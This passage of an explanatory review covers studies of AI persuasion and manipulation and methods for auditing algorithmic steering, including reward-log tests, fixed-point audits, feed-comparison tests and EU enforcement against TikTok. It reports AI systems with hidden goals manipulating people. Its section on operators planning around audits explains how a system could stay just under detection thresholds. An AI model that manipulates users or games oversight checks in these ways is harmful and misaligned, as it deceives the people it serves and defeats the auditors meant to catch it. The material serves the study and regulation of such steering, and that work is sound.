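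The tactics made no clear difference to people's decisions, and in financial decisions more people noticed that something was wrong. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The tactics seemed to shift people's ratings somewhat more in financial decisions, but less in emotional ones. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough to influence people, which means an operator wouldn't need expertise in psychology.

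Two models also had very similar effects in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which measured belief changes in manipulative conversations. Most of its 1,035 participants talked with GPT-4o, and a further test with 115 people used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversations.

### Newer models and expert persuaders

Experienced human persuaders should be good at reading their listeners. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), such persuaders competed with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models followed one general strategy, which was to provide information.

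AI beat ordinary people by 8.2 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed its lead to 4.1 points.

When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. The limits reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points, nearly ten times what personalization added in the earlier experiments, though the models and issues were different.

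The uniform strategy worked on many kinds of people. When the researchers divided listeners by demographics, politics and psychology into 49 overlapping groups, the AI had a significant advantage over human persuaders in 45 of them. Its advantage varied between groups, from 3.3 to 9.0 points, but this doesn't show that a different message would have worked better on any of them.

### From opinions to actions

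Changing an opinion doesn't always change what a person does. In a final experiment, the same team found that AI raised more than three times as much in real donations to Save the Children as professional canvassers did.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and across conditions the two effects were almost uncorrelated.

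Information no longer had an advantage: of eight strategies, the one based on facts about the issue produced the smallest increase in signatures, 16.2 points. A prompt that combined all the strategies and let the model choose among them during the conversation produced the largest increase, 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how to act came second, at 21.2 points, so a single fixed strategy produced most of the effect. The combined prompt's 2.5-point lead may come from adapting to the individual, or just from using more techniques.

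Knowing whether a listener already supports the cause could still help a great deal. The increase in signatures came mainly from existing supporters, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't already support the cause. A campaign that wants signatures should therefore look for supporters, which takes one survey question and no detailed model of each listener.

There is less evidence on how long these effects last. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. Participants in all these studies were also paid, and signing a petition takes little effort. Outside a survey, a persuader first has to get people to start a long political conversation with it.

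### What a uniform persuader can ignore

A leader with one strategy for everyone can test a few candidates on real people and keep the best, which avoids most of the problems of modelling individuals. With the standard deviation assumed above, about 1,200 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting the information prompt's 2.29-point advantage. Because the leader needs no simulator, a model gap can arise only if the test participants differ from the eventual audience or behave differently in a test.

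This leader may achieve less than the maximum, especially when the right message depends on facts that only the listener knows, as in the game with the rational bot. But for political opinions the loss appears to be small. Based on the 2025 figures, a ban on using personal data would reduce the average effect from about 8.9 points to 8.5, or by about 5%. In the experiment with debaters, limiting the AI to human length and speed removed about 30% of its effect. Such a limit applies regardless of how much the leader knows about the listener.

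## Detecting steering from outside

Steering is harder to check than whether a chatbot keeps to a limit on message length, which anyone can do by counting words. Steering is the difference between what a person did and what they would have done under some baseline, and the evidence for that difference is scattered.

| Who is looking | What they can see | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Their own screen and the results of their own choices | The options and rewards they missed |
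| Researchers with volunteers | What the volunteers saw and clicked, and how they react to changes | The operator's goals, and everyone who didn't volunteer |
| An auditor who can query the system | The feeds it produces for test users | How real people respond |
| An auditor with the logs | Everything the system showed or withheld, and each response | What people would have done otherwise |
| The operator | All of the above, plus its own experiments | What people would have done with no system at all |

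### A test on the reward log

The 100-trial task from the section on reward schedules shows how much a log can add. The designer must assign 25 rewards to each option, and the log confirms that it did, so the totals look fair. Suppose a participant chose the target 70 times and found 20 of its rewards, and chose the other option 30 times and found 2. (These numbers are illustrative.)

If the software placed the other option's rewards without regard to the participant's choices, 30 × 25/100 = 7.5 of them should have fallen on those 30 trials. The standard deviation of this number is

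√(30 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 70/99) ≈ 2.0,

where the last factor accounts for the fixed total of 25. Finding only 2 is therefore about 2.8 standard deviations low. Chance alone would produce 2 or fewer in about one session in 270.

The participant can't run this test because they don't know they missed 23 of the other option's rewards. Their total of 22 rewards also looks normal, since they could expect 25 with a standard deviation of 2.8. An auditor with the log can run the test because they see all 50 rewards. If the designer published the 25-reward rule, a participant who kept count could run it too.

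The calculation assumes that choices and reward placements are independent, which is never quite true because people learn from rewards. If a schedule fixed in advance puts most of the other option's rewards near the end, participants who find few rewards in that option at first will switch to the target and miss the later ones. The count will then be low even though the software never reacted to anyone.

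An auditor could separate these cases by swapping participants. For each schedule in the log, the auditor substitutes a different participant's choices and counts how many of the other option's rewards that participant would have found. If the software doesn't use people's choices to set the schedule, the substitutes should find about as many as the original participants did. If it places those rewards on trials where it predicts a particular person will choose the target, that person will find fewer than a substitute would.

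A fixed schedule can pass the swap test and still steer people. In the Choice Engineering Competition, the best fixed schedule got people to choose the target about 65% of the time, and the best program that reacted to their choices reached about 70%. Those are gains of about 15 and 20 points over the 50% baseline, so even a perfectly enforced ban on reacting to individuals would have removed only about a quarter of the effect.

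### Looking for a change in the person

*Attractor Inversion*, a paper by George, Iyer and colleagues on the website of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an audit that examines people's behaviour instead of where rewards are placed. The team fitted recurrent networks with only four hidden units to choices made in the two-option and go/no-go tasks, with and without a trained adversary.

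A network this small is easy to inspect. If we repeatedly feed it the same event, such as choosing one option and getting nothing, its prediction for the next choice can settle at a steady value, called a fixed point. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing attractor geometry in human decision making via low-dimensional RNNs*, had also used small networks to describe human decisions in terms of fixed points.

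In the two-option task, the fixed point for unrewarded choices moved from −0.24 to +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If these values are log-odds, the predicted chance of choosing one of the options rose from 44% to 75%. In the go/no-go task, the fixed point for no-go shapes moved from −2.81 to +1.32.

These changes are large, but a fixed point describes what the fitted network would do after an endless run of identical events, which no participant experiences. In the go/no-go experiment described earlier, the adversary added only about two errors per person in 35 no-go trials. A fixed point might therefore be a sensitive sign of steering but a poor measure of its size.

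George and colleagues also report that a person's baseline fixed point predicts how susceptible they will be (*r* = −0.60), accounting for 36% of the variation in susceptibility. The people who resisted made up 36% of the total and were close to indifferent at baseline.

Part of this correlation could be an artefact. If susceptibility means the shift in a person's fixed point, it is the final value minus the baseline. A low baseline then goes with a large shift even if the baseline and final values are unrelated. In that case the slope would be −1, and the reported slope is −0.86. Measuring each baseline twice, once to make the prediction and once to calculate the shift, would remove the part of the effect that comes from measurement error.

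George and colleagues propose auditing for steering by fitting a small network to each user's log and flagging anyone whose fixed point drifts outside the natural range. Unlike the test on the reward log, this audit needs only the person's choices and the rewards they received, which users could supply without the operator's help.

### False alarms

An audit that flags individual users will mostly flag users who weren't steered if steering is rare. Suppose an operator steers 1% of a million users, and the audit flags 80% of the steered users but also 5% of everyone else. It flags 8,000 people correctly and 49,500 incorrectly, so only 14% of the flags are right.

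An auditor judging the operator can pool evidence across people without identifying each person affected. If ten participants each chose the other option 30 times and found an average of 2.5 of its rewards, the shortfall would be almost 8 standard deviations. Pooling rules out chance, but not bias. If people's habits drift for a reason other than steering, more data will make the auditor more confident in the wrong conclusion.

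The natural range is also much easier to establish in a laboratory, where the two options are identical by design and a comparison group can receive random rewards. On a real platform, a user's habits may change because one kind of content is better. The comparison group would also already be using an optimized feed, so the "natural" range might include the effects of steering.

### An operator that plans around the audit

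An operator that knows how the audit works can treat it as one more constraint on the set *X* of permitted moves, so the audit's effectiveness depends on how much steering the remaining moves allow.

Suppose the auditor flags any session in which a participant chose the other option 30 times but found fewer than 4 of its rewards. The operator can avoid the flag by letting the participant find exactly 4. The other option then appears to give a reward 13% of the time, while the target still appears to give one 29% of the time, so most of the false impression remains.

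Pooling sessions makes much smaller shortfalls detectable. Over 10,000 such sessions, an average shortfall of 0.04 rewards per session would be two standard deviations, so the operator could hide almost nothing this way. The operator could still switch to a method that the test doesn't cover, such as a fixed schedule that delivers the target's rewards at well-chosen times.

It is less clear how much an adversary could influence people without the fixed-point audit detecting it. One way to test this would be to train an adversary with a penalty for moving the fixed point and measure how much of its influence on people it loses.

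### Measuring power over a population

Performative power, introduced in the first section, measures how far a firm could move people on average, so using it doesn't require diagnosing individuals. An investigator can find a lower bound for it without knowing the firm's goals, code or market.

Hardt and colleagues proved that a firm that wants accurate predictions can use steering to reduce its average error by at most 4*LP*, where *P* is its performative power and *L* measures how sharply the error changes with the data. If *P* is 0.01 and *L* is 1, steering can reduce the error by at most 0.04. However, measuring firms one at a time can miss the danger of collusion. In one of their models, many firms each have little power, but if they collude they have as much as a monopoly.

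The search experiment by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues shows how outsiders can obtain such a bound. Their browser extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds while it chose an arrangement at random. It kept the same arrangement for each query, so reloading the page didn't change the order. It never stored the queries or the sites people visited. The researchers discarded each person's first four days of clicks, when people might have been most aware of taking part.

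Swapping the first two results on Google cut the original top result's share of clicks from 43% to 24%. Google's performative power, measured by whether people click that result, is therefore at least 0.19. Swapping the first and third results raises the bound to 0.27. Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average.

The researchers personally contacted the 85 participants, so the sample may not represent all Google users. But the European Commission had reported a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. The Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

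To apply the measurement to that case, an investigator must know how much of a rival's traffic depends on its ranking. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives an example that assumes, among other things, that 80% of a site's search referrals come from Google and that 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Under these assumptions, the 66% loss of clicks from a lower ranking combined with ads and shopping boxes becomes a loss of about 30%.

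### Comparing a feed with a baseline feed

The search experiment measured people's reactions. An auditor can also look for steering without observing anyone's behaviour, by comparing what a platform shows with what it would have shown under some neutral rule.

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed an audit for rules that require a platform to treat two kinds of user alike, for example by showing the same medical advice to left-leaning and right-leaning users. Cen, Mądry and Shah (2023), in *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media*, adapted it to compare each user's feed with a baseline feed of content the user has agreed to see, such as posts from accounts they follow. The auditor can use invented users and needs no access to the platform's code:

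1. Ask the platform for a filtered feed and a baseline feed for the same user, each with *m* posts.
2. Estimate the features *θ* of each feed, such as the share of posts on each topic.
3. Fail the platform if the difference between the two estimates is too large for chance:

(*θ*′ − *θ*″)ᵀ *I* (*θ*′ − *θ*″) > (2/*m*) *χ*²(1 − *α*).

*I* is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely a post reveals *θ*, and *α* is the accepted rate of false alarms per user. *χ*² comes from a standard statistical table. The auditor calculates the left side once with *I* from each feed, and the platform fails if either result exceeds the limit.

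If a feed passes, its posts carry nearly the same information as the baseline's, so their effects on any later decision should be hard to tell apart. This approach has no model gap because it needs no model of the follower.

The test can still allow large differences. Suppose 20% of posts in a baseline feed are celebrity gossip, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm across all the users it tests.

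| Posts in each feed | Users tested | Highest share of gossip that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 23.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 26% |
| 100 | 1 | 31% |
| 100 | 100 | 40% |

With 100 users and short feeds, the platform can double the gossip in everyone's feed and still pass the audit. Testing more users makes each test more lenient, because the auditor must limit the total rate of false alarms. Pooling the users' data would easily reveal the pattern, but the procedure judges each user separately.

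The test also treats the posts in a feed as independent draws from the same source, so their order doesn't affect the result unless the auditor includes position among the features. A platform could show the baseline's posts in a different order and pass, even though order strongly affects what people click.

Cen and colleagues note that a platform can also run the test itself and determine in advance, with certainty, whether it will pass for a given set of test users. Cen and Shah analysed a platform that maximizes its own objective subject to passing. They found conditions under which the audit reduces that objective only slightly, and showed that it gives the platform an incentive to add variety. This may be because a varied feed reveals less about *θ*, which makes *I* in the formula smaller and allows a larger difference to pass.

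The baseline can move. If the extra gossip leads the user to follow more gossip accounts, the baseline might rise from 20% to 25%. The highest share of gossip that passes with one user and 100 posts would then rise from 31% to 37%. Another proposal, *Mathematical Framework for Online Social Media Auditing* (2022), compares feeds over a period instead of one at a time, which suits steering that builds up slowly.

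### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting changes in people's preferences directly. Let *θₜ* now stand for a person's preferences at time *t*, *π* for the system's policy and *π*₀ for a baseline policy. The system's influence at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = *d*(average *θₜ* under *π*, average *θₜ* under *π*₀),

where *d* is some measure of distance. The system must satisfy two limits:

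Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B* and Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ*max for every *t*.

*B* is the total influence budget, which forbids shifts beyond a set size. Carroll and colleagues instead used a penalty, which made a recommender weigh engagement against similar shifts.

Suppose a recommender raises a person's interest in gossip from 30% to 40% in the first week and keeps it there, when it would have stayed at 30% under the baseline. Δ is then 0.1 every week. If *B* is 1, the budget runs out after ten weeks, although the system caused no further change after the first week. A lasting change therefore uses far more of the budget than a brief one of the same size, which may be what a regulator wants.

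In the formula, *δ*max limits how far the person is from the baseline at any moment, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on the speed of change. A sudden jump of 0.1 from the baseline is allowed if *δ*max is 0.1. To limit speed, the rule would have to restrict how much Δ can grow from one step to the next.

The formula also compares averages, so an auditor would have to calculate Δ for each person to catch a system that pushes some users left and others right.

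As with other baselines for preferences, checking the budget requires a fitted model or a randomized experiment. When preferences are hidden, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed situation. They do not specify the distance, the limits or the baseline, and they note that the right baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor rather than no tutor.

### What EU law asks investigators to prove

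The European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2, 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted guidelines on the ban. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, describes these guidelines as non-binding.

The Commission's original draft covered only subliminal techniques, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece written while the law was still a draft, cited a meta-analysis that found that the effects of such techniques were small and not statistically significant. The piece argued that the law should cover other techniques too. The final text, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, also bans "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".

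According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines require an investigator to establish that someone placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it, as well as every element in the table below. The last two columns apply these elements to the measurements in this section.

| Element | What the guidelines require | Evidence that could help | What it would leave open |
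|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Reward logs, internal documents | Whether an unusual pattern counts as manipulation |
| Objective or effect | Either one is enough | Training goals for the objective, randomized experiments for the effect | Little, if the experiment is sound |
| Material distortion | A seriously impaired ability to make an informed decision, and a decision the person would not otherwise have made | Randomized experiments, as in the search study | Whether people who chose differently were less able to decide |
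| Significant harm | Physical, psychological or financial harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Records of health or spending | All of it, since none of the measurements above records harm |
| Causal link | A plausible connection from technique to behaviour to harm | An experiment that follows people long enough to see harm | Whether the result holds outside the experiment |

Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, reads the guidelines as requiring only that the system use manipulative techniques, not that any human intend to deceive. On that reading, the ban would cover an assistant that learned from users' ratings to manipulate them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate steps to prevent it.

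Detecting distortion requires knowing how people would have chosen otherwise, which a randomized experiment can show for a group. If reordering results cuts clicks on one of them from 43% to 24%, the new order changed at least 19 choices in every 100, but the experiment doesn't show which ones. This may not be a serious obstacle, because the act covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as an individual's.

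Harm is the hardest element to prove. An auditor might prove that the reward-schedule adversary hid rewards and changed people's choices, but the ban would not apply because the participants lost only a few cents. The guidelines also allow transparent, accurate persuasion, so influence that works even when the leader discloses its rule would often be lawful.

### Duties for recommender systems

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. Auditors could also use that feed as a baseline. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks their systems create.

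On November 6, 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the duties on risk. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that shows more of whatever a user engages with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The videos the officials examined were legal and followed TikTok's own rules, and the harm came from repetition.

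Investigators obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. An official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. They found that TikTok had identified some of the risks but had not analysed them properly or set up adequate safeguards. They also found that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while, so users who rely on it to retrain their feed, as in Shirali's model, get no lasting benefit.

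The Commission kept its specific testing methods secret to make them harder for platforms to game, which also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how often the tests raise false alarms. TikTok can examine the evidence and contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue.

This case should be easier to prove than one under the AI Act's ban, because the Commission has to show that TikTok handled a risk badly, not that a manipulative technique changed people's decisions and harmed them. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would require even less proof. It would forbid platforms from relying only on engagement signals when recommending content to children, so an investigator would only need to show which signals the system uses.

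The best evidence of harm may already be in a platform's own files. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok made changes meant to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. If TikTok chose that group at random and recorded how people fared, comparing the group with everyone else would show how much harm the changes prevented.
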